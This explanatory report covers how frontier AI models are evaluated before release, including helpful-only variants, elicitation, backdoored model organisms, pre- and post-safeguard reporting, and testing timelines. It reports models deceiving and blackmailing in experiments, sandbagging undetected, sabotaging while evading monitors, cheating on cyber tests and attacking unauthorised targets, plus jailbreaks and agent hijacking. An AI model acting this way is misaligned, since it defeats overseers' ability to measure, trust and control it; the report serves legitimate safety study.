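# Separating Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluation from Commercial AI Releases

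## How an AI model is tested and released

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before people outside the developer can use it. Release makes the model available to outside users, either to everyone or to a chosen group. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have traditionally done much of their testing in the days or weeks before a launch, so safety testing and product preparation tend to share a schedule and staff, and often involve the same model. Critics of this arrangement, and some of the companies, have looked for ways to separate the two. The options depend on how a model is developed, what evaluators look for and what forms a release can take.

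### From training data to public use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, which often overlap in practice. Developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter a training dataset, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, engineers feed the data to the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly parts of its network influence one another, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. HuffPost Greece, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could first improve its protection of the weights and its standards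 for the models' behaviour.

Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Each checkpoint can run as a model, so testers can examine it before training ends. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic as saying that its dangerous-capability tests for that model covered two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a helpful-only version, which follows requests but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a standard test can be uninformative on a model that has not yet had its later training. A checkpoint may also differ from the model users get. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the non-profit evaluator METR examined an early version of an Anthropic model, and that version was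 stronger at AI research than the released one.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff show it examples of good answers, or reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the others. Safety training is part of this stage. For example, the developer rewards the model for declining a request for help with a weapon. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

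The trained model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Engineers add such parts to make the model more useful and safer, for instance with a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

A developer's staff often use a model before customers do. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each used internally for months before release. Part of that time goes to testing and refinement, but developers also have reason to keep a model that writes software or helps with research from rivals. Google was by then generating over a quarter of its new code with AI. Internal use can also shape the next model before the public has seen the current one. Anthropic will wait at least two weeks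 after the end of training before it uses a model to help train its successor, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

Assessment teams inside the company do most of the formal evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in a report on third-party assessments, describes two rounds of this work. The first measures what the model can do, and the second checks whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outside assessors can confirm or supplement either round, and Anthropic has announced a partnership in which some outside assessors will work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The company often changes the model in response to the results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, described a cycle of testing and fixing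 that leads up to the release decision.

Several developers have published safety frameworks to guide the decision to release a model. These list in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The people who make the decision can approve the release, require more safeguards, limit who can use the model or postpone the release. They normally have the authority to stop a launch or even a training run, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some companies keep them separate from the people who run the tests. At launch the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the test results, though NPR found that details of how testers reached those results can be scant.

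Some developers do not disclose whether they follow this sequence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention pre-deployment safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results.

After release, developers study user feedback, look for misuse and update the system. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, proposes testing a model again after significant changes, such as when a developer connects it to web search or outsiders discover a new way to get round its safeguards. A model may therefore be retested several times while it is on the market. Developers also rely on monitoring to catch what earlier measures miss. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)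 calls this layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring "defence-in-depth".

### What evaluators look for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials with human subjects. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. In red-teaming, people probe the model for flaws, often as an attacker would. The taxonomy sorts tests by objective into maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies.

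A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability. Testers generally run it after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails. They may use prompts, software tools or further training to bring the ability out, a process called elicitation. The AI Security Institute often uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Finding the flag shows that the model can carry out the necessary hacking steps, and a computer can score the result.

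An uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task. One group of volunteers attempts the steps of a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and a control group attempts them with web search alone. The difference between the two groups' results indicates how much risk the model adds beyond what a determined person could already do.

Some of these tests provide much stronger evidence than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's account of current practice, the approach that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A stronger approach is to test for a bottleneck, a skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. If the model cannot supply that skill, the bottleneck remains even if everyone can use the model. The most direct approach,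 which also takes the most resources, is to simulate a large part of an attack from end to end. Such a trial may overstate the danger because its organisers give volunteers a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It may also miss a real danger if the sample is too small or the scenario is wrong.

Developers also test whether a model tends to misbehave, for example by lying or doing things that nobody assigned. A model can be capable of harm without being inclined to cause it, and the Forum's taxonomy has no class for this tendency. AI Frontiers describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models and found that all of them engaged in deception and even blackmail when this helped them achieve their goals.

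Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make such a test informative about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings. Evaluators also worry that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Mallen still sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

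Safeguard evaluations test the model with its protections in place. A red-teamer might try to extract information that would help create a new pathogen, and the safeguards pass if they prevent it. A single blunt question is a weak test because, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains, a model may respond properly at first but stop doing so once the user has gradually changed the context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports separate results for single questions and longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The Forum's taxonomy calls for new safeguard tests whenever the developer changes the protections, trains the model further or adds a tool.

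### Forms of release

The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which companies, academics and civil-society groups developed together, sets out four categories of release:

- Open access: the developer publishes the model's weights, so that others can run and modify the model themselves.
- Restricted API and hosted access: users reach the model only through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests), and the developer can limit and monitor what they do.
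- Closed development: only staff and a few outside testers have access, before any public launch.
- Research release: the developer shares a model to demonstrate an idea, and commercial use would take considerable further work.

Evaluation before release matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model afterward. Nobody can recall open weights, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. According to Transformer, people discovered only after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate despite its eventual withdrawal. A company that hosts its own model can fix or withdraw it, which helps most with harms that build up gradually, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, and much less with sudden, severe harms.

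The Partnership's categories describe how people reach a model, but not who those people are or which safeguards apply to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much these can vary within one category. The two are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted individuals and organisations. Mythos is an example of limited release, meaning release to a small, chosen group.

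Testing and release can also overlap. When early results suggest little risk, developers may give access to trusted partners, or to users under tight usage limits, while in-house evaluation continues.

### The two purposes

An evaluation should find what could go wrong, including capabilities that nobody would sell. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic measured how well a helpful-only variant could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. The test did not make the product more appealing, but it showed what the model could do for a propagandist if its safety training failed.

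A release should give users something useful and earn revenue. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) opens with the model's gains in planning, tool use and coding, and with its lower prices than a larger model. After an introductory discount, customers would pay $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to the model and $15 per million it produces. The safety results fill one short paragraph of the opening. Timing also has commercial value. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that the November 2026 launch came just before the company's stock-market debut and amid strong competition from OpenAI.

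These purposes overlap, since customers also want a model that behaves reliably. They conflict most when the same ability can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can find software flaws can help engineers fix them or criminals exploit them. In tests without the finished product's safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 assisted with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models Anthropic compared, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Stricter filters can also block harmless work, and Anthropic expected those on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some.

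### Four senses of "separate"

Separating evaluation from release can mean any of four things, and a developer can do one without the others.

Testers may examine a different version of the model from the one on sale. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it used a helpful-only version to measure the model's ability to run an influence campaign, while the fully trained model continued to refuse such requests.

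OpenAI plans to let outside groups assess its models during training, not just before launch, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

At most leading developers, the team that assesses a model is separate from the team that builds it, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Test results may also inform decisions other than whether to launch the model. For example, if tests partway through training reveal a worrying ability, a developer may tighten security for the rest of the training run, whatever it later decides about selling the model.

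## How models built to reveal risks differ from products

A test version and a product usually start from the same trained model. Evaluators then alter the model, or the software around it, to answer a particular question. They may remove the safeguards to find out what the model could do for a criminal who got past them, or add tools and computing time to find the upper limit of an ability. They may also deliberately train a flaw into a model to study it. These changes make a test more informative about a particular risk, but they make the model less like the one customers use.

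### The release candidate without safeguards

A release candidate is the version of a model that a developer intends to launch if the tests go well. How evaluators remove its safeguards depends on where those safeguards are. Evaluators can switch off classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, and they can leave out the developer's standing instructions to the model. Refusal training is harder to undo because it has changed the model's weights.

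*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two ways to get a model that does not refuse. If the developer taught the model to be useful first and to refuse later, evaluators can use a checkpoint from between the two stages. Developers who teach both at once have no such checkpoint, so they have to make a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation.

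The FAR.AI team further trained Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public. The models then refused far fewer requests but kept their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. A helpful-only version is a good guide to what the product could do only if the extra training leaves the model's abilities intact, as it did here. The result covers factual knowledge, though, and may not hold for tasks that take many steps.

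If some refusals remain, a model can look less capable than it is, because evaluators can mistake a refusal for an inability. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues found that the models had still refused some requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they refused. Researchers at FAR.AI propose that such models should, at a minimum, comply with every request they are able to fulfil.

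Testing a model without safeguards shows roughly how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed. For example, a user might find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals. A customer might retrain the model through a fine-tuning service, which lets outsiders adjust a model that the developer hosts. A thief might steal the weights. The test can't show how likely these failures are, or how often an ordinary user would receive a harmful answer.

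Developers often remove only some of the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes tests with different safeguards removed. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers that protect the product. In its deception tests, it left out the standard instructions that discourage deceptive behaviour. OpenAI tests the bare model because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its safety standard, even though the product has further protections. A reader therefore has to check which protections were active for each figure.

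### The model pushed to its limit

Elicitation usually starts with a model that has few or no safeguards, since refusals would hide its abilities. Evaluators can also change the prompts and tools and let the model work for longer. They treat a dangerous success as informative even if an ordinary user would never achieve it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released that year would break through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's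 hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI treated even these results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved them. In an earlier study, AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changed how capable a model appeared, how difficult a task it could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. Reports of elicitation results should therefore state the budget and tools used.

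The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at first. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test may have understated the models' capabilities, and real companies may be harder to attack than the simulated one.

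A model can also distort its own score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. A model can also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that when GPT-6 Astra was instructed to sandbag, it could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. The experiment did not show that the model tends to sandbag unprompted.

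Some tests remove an ability to see what the model can still do without it. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, so the company tested Astra with this reasoning turned off. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models could under the same restriction. OpenAI had no plans to offer customers that setting, but the test was useful because a monitor has less to read when a model can do more without written reasoning.

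### The model organism

Biologists study fruit flies and mice partly because they can breed animals with a known defect. AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" for a model with a deliberately added flaw, or one trained under conditions likely to produce a flaw. Since researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a method for finding or removing the flaw works.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, by co-author Narmeen Oozeer and others. The researchers planted a flaw called a back door, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They used a version of the Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. They then looked for a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. With the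 right vector, the trigger almost never produced the hidden behaviour.

Next, they tested whether a remedy found in a small model would work in larger ones. They used a simple neural network to translate the vector for a Qwen model three times as large and for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The trigger had set off the hidden behaviour about 100% of the time in these models, and the translated vector cut this to less than 5%. Vectors made specifically for the larger models gave rates within two percentage points of this.

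The experiment shows that researchers can remove this kind of flaw and transfer the remedy to another model, but not that any product has a back door. The researchers also faced an easier problem than a developer would, because they had planted the flaw themselves and knew what would trigger it. A flaw that arises by accident during training may have no clear trigger, and a remedy that works in a model with three billion parameters may not work in one many times larger.

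Upadhyay and colleagues use such results to argue for another kind of stand-in. They want the law to require leading developers to publish a small "analog" of each major model, trained on the same data and between 0.5% and 5% of its size. They estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost about $93,000. Outside researchers could then study something close to the product without access to the product's weights. However, developers would publish the analog one to three months after the main model, too late to affect the decision to release it. The analog would also deliberately lack the larger model's full abilities, so it would be a poor guide to dangers that come from those abilities.

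Evaluators can sometimes get similar information by instructing a model to misbehave instead of training it to. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks in a reconstruction of the company's own systems, along with a secret instruction to carry out some sabotage and hide it from the monitors. OpenAI removed that instruction from the record before the monitors saw it. Because OpenAI knew when sabotage had occurred, it could count how often a monitor missed it. A sensitive monitor that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions missed almost none of the sabotage, but Astra sometimes kept the company's regular monitoring system from issuing its most urgent alert. The test measured the monitors and Astra's ability to evade them, but it does not indicate how often Astra would attempt sabotage on its own.

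### Comparison with the product version

The table below compares typical examples of each, though individual tests vary. One model can fit two of the descriptions, as when evaluators remove its safeguards and then test the most it can do.

| | Release candidate without safeguards | Model pushed to its limit | Model organism | Product version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Same as the product, or with extra training to stop refusals | Sometimes extra training on the test task | Training that plants or encourages a flaw, often in a small model | Training to be useful and to refuse harmful requests |
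| **Safeguards** | Some or all absent | Usually absent | Depends on the experiment | All in place |
| **Tools** | Those the test requires | Whatever improves the result | Usually few | Those the customer has chosen or paid for |
| **Users** | Evaluators | Evaluators with expertise in the task | Researchers | Customers, including some with bad intentions |
| **Success measure** | A clear view of what the safeguards were hiding | The highest score the model can reach | A known flaw that researchers can detect or remove | Useful answers, with little harm and few needless refusals |
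| **Acceptable failure** | Harmful answers that stay within the test | A successful attack on a simulated target | The planted flaw | Minor errors and some needless refusals |

A product team would try to eliminate most of the behaviour that counts as a success in the test versions. The same behaviour can cause real harm if a test version escapes its test environment, as happened in AISI's cyber testing in July 2026. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that the models involved were not on sale in the configurations AISI used.

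### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report test results from before safeguards are added, to estimate what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, and from afterward, to show how well the safeguards work. Either set can mislead without the other, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test might become very dangerous once someone finds a new jailbreak, while one that answers every dangerous request might know too little to help anyone.

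The authors combine the two results in a chart with four outcomes:

| | Product refuses dangerous requests | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities before safeguards** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe to release, but better safeguards are necessary before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous abilities before safeguards** | May be safe through a restricted API, but not as open weights | Stronger safeguards are necessary before any release |

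Suppose a developer is about to launch a model that can answer chemistry questions. Its helpful-only version answers 72% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions correctly, and the product version complies with 8% of dangerous requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account by the same FAR.AI authors, uses illustrative limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. The model exceeds the accuracy limit but not the compliance limit, which puts it in the lower left of the table. The developer could offer it through an API with suitable restrictions, but should not publish the weights. It should also protect the weights from theft and hold back any fine-tuning service until its safeguards are highly reliable.

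If the developer had tested only the product version, it would have seen the 8% and might have considered publishing the weights. The 72% from the helpful-only version would not, by itself, have let the developer judge whether an API was safe. If someone later published a jailbreak that raised compliance to 35%, the model would move to the lower right of the table, and the developer would need to strengthen its safeguards before going ahead.

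The 8% figure may understate how often a determined user succeeds, because that user can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about 34% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others readily. OpenAI's tests against persistent attackers account for repeated attempts by passing the model only if it avoids unsafe help in every one.

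OpenAI's handling of Astra resembles the lower-left case. OpenAI concluded from testing that Astra, without safeguards, could find and combine software flaws well enough to reach the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety framework for cybersecurity. Partly because of this finding, OpenAI required the product to have safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company added monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power.

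The FAR.AI researchers also applied their chart to four models that newer ones have since replaced: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions that the products rarely refused, and treated the scores as a minimum estimate of each model's knowledge. They then used a model to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe.

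GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%. With the accuracy limit at 60%, GPT-4o fell in the lower right of the table and o1 in the lower left, while Claude and Gemini were in the upper left. With the limit at 80%, all four models counted as lacking dangerous abilities. The limits were arbitrary and the sample of 39 requests was small, so the exercise illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the models. The survey of company practice is also out of date. At the time, OpenAI had reported results from before and after safeguards for o1, while Anthropic had concentrated on tests before safeguards and Google on tests after them.

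One objection to running both tests is that a developer needs only one good argument that a model is safe. If tests show that the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate doesn't matter for the release. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still helps a developer prepare for a more capable model. This is a good reason to run both tests, but they partly concede the objection, because the second result may not be necessary for the current release. The case for both is stronger when the model has dangerous abilities, since the developer then has to know how well the safeguards work and what would happen if they failed.

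Another objection is that a test may miss abilities that a better prompt or tool would bring out. The authors accept this, and recommend treating the results as minimums and leaving a margin for error. A helpful-only model would also be a target for theft, so they recommend that developers restrict access to it and secure it well. They concede that their chart mainly addresses misuse. It assumes that a model either refuses or fulfils a user's dangerous request, but a model may also do something harmful that nobody requested.

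### The test of GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

AISI examined this possibility in GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation with no connection to live systems, with the cyber classifiers off, and checked whether the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

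OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such behaviour, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the product would attack someone. Signs that the environment was a simulation may also have changed the model's behaviour. The increase from one model to the next still provides information about the underlying models, and suggests that the product depends more on its safeguards than its predecessors did.

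How often Astra behaved this way depended heavily on its instructions. In results OpenAI published at launch, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Customers write their own instructions, and many will write them less carefully than an evaluator would, so neither figure clearly predicts how often the product will behave this way.

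Astra looked much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test, but much better in OpenAI's own test of a similar tendency. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier but unauthorised target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Both OpenAI and AISI had switched off cyber safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the difference. OpenAI warned that Astra's zero was limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result supports that warning.

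### Applying test results to the product

Test versions often overstate a product's risk, but by varying amounts. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm, such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases, in realistic office tasks. It ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions on when the model should stop and ask for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. For unauthorised transactions alone, Sol's rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

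An evaluator who had seen only the results without the policy could not have calculated the results with it by reducing each figure by a standard amount. The policy also did not improve every result. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. OpenAI had also chosen ambiguous tasks with many opportunities for error, so even the lower figures probably exaggerate how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

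A test version can also miss risks that come from the rest of the product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the system and later tested the released version, where it found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought an attacker could not exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Testing the model without its surrounding software would not have revealed this combination.

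The product can also change after the tests. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards probably made the product safer than the tested version. Late training could just as well improve a dangerous skill or weaken refusals, and the earlier results would then understate the risk. In the Anthropic model that METR tested early, late changes affected both abilities and safeguards.

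System cards deal with this mismatch in several ways. Anthropic tested successive checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which lets evaluators see whether a result holds up as training continues. OpenAI's card for Astra sometimes specifies which version an outside group used. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a "near-final, representative version", while the security company Gray Swan tested a checkpoint with safeguards enabled. Calling a version "representative" is the developer's judgment, which the developer could support most directly by repeating some of the tests on the final model and publishing both sets of results.

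OpenAI also repeated old jailbreaks on Astra to check that problems it had fixed earlier had not returned. It wrote some of its tests for Astra only after training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on them. These measures make the results more relevant to the released model, but later updates can still make the results out of date. OpenAI warns that the card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

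The card for Astra changed several times in its first month. On September 22, OpenAI corrected some health results because it had set up the tests wrongly, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was already on sale, but customers could now use it in a new product. The original tests were not necessarily a good guide to how it would behave there.

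## What a launch date does to testing

Timing causes part of the mismatch between the model evaluators test and the one users get. A launch date can leave evaluators too few days with the finished model, so they start on an earlier version or run fewer tests. This pressure affects every step of the release gate, the decision point at which test results can stop, delay or restrict a release. However, the date also forces the company to make a decision, which test results can change.

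### The steps of the release gate

The developer first needs a candidate checkpoint. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produced candidates for updates to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model for launch. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers lose that time. Developers can reduce the loss by giving testers an unfinished version. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models before they launched in April 2025. Testing then begins before the candidate is final, so someone has to check that the results still hold for the final version.

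OpenAI's own tests in 2025 included automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with expert staff. The process ended with an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI studied their ratings and habits. Automated tests are the easiest to fit into a short schedule. Hands-on sessions and trials with volunteers are harder to speed up, so a fixed launch date is more likely to cut them short.

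Outside testers depend on the developer for access and often receive it only when the model is close to its final form. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a safety index of AI companies, asked developers whether outside tests ended before staff began using a model widely. xAI reported that they did for Grok-4. OpenAI's outside testers finished with GPT-5 after the company's staff were using it widely. Their results could still affect the launch, but they came too late for the decision to let staff use the model.

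Results are most useful if the developer has time to act on them and the testers have time to check the repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such cycle. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to the model on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its first findings on October 30. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening that catches dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. With the biological classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI sent updated configurations on November 6, and an updated variant refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection behind the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four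 days before the launch.

The cycle was incomplete for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. After six hours of expert red-teaming, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own red-teaming campaigns confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not verify the final configuration. Transformer gives no reason, so a shortage of time may not have been the cause.

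The release decision comes next, and the system card usually appears with the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the release, and shortly before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that test details would follow in the system card. Outsiders therefore see most of the evidence too late to influence the decision. Some of it appears even later. OpenAI added a section to the o3 system card eight days after launch. SecureBio published its summary of the GPT-6.2 tests 15 days after that model's release, and METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its GPT-4o report to August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

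### Documented testing windows

Developers do not always disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that appear in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Entries in the table that rest on this list alone are second-hand.

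The table lists access and work separately because the two can differ considerably. For example, METR received o1-preview nine days before its launch but stopped testing after six days. Entries from before 2026 may not reflect current practice.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Access | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History: 2023–2025* | | | | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | Not stated | miclchen |
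| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Red-teamers | From about 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | Not stated | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | From September 3 | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, to an earlier checkpoint | Not stated | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI; miclchen |
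| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok-4, 2025 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | From July 10 | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AISI | From September 22 | Less than a week | Future of Life Institute; miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From November 4 | 2 weeks | miclchen |
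| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | AISI | Not stated | 8 days, from November 13 | miclchen |
| | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| *2026* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | miclchen |
| | CAISI | One week | Not stated | miclchen |
| | Apollo Research | First checkpoint on January 24 | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days, April 2–9 | miclchen |
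| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | SecureBio | From October 26 | 18 days to the final report | SecureBio |

The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI meant working days. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 are for the outside tester with the longest access, so other testers may have had less.

Outside testers had much less time with most later models than with GPT-4, but the decline was not steady. METR had about four weeks between first access and the launch of GPT-5. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of earlier models. Six months later, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Few of the testing periods reach the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most such evaluations.

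The table can't establish an industry-wide trend, because different organisations tested different models for different risks. Many developers have also published no figures, and their testing windows may have been longer or shorter. METR (2026), for example, listed the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but not how long the access lasted.

Even a stated testing window can overstate how long evaluators had with the version meant for release. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, but it received the updated launch candidates only seven days before the report.

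### Effects on the evidence

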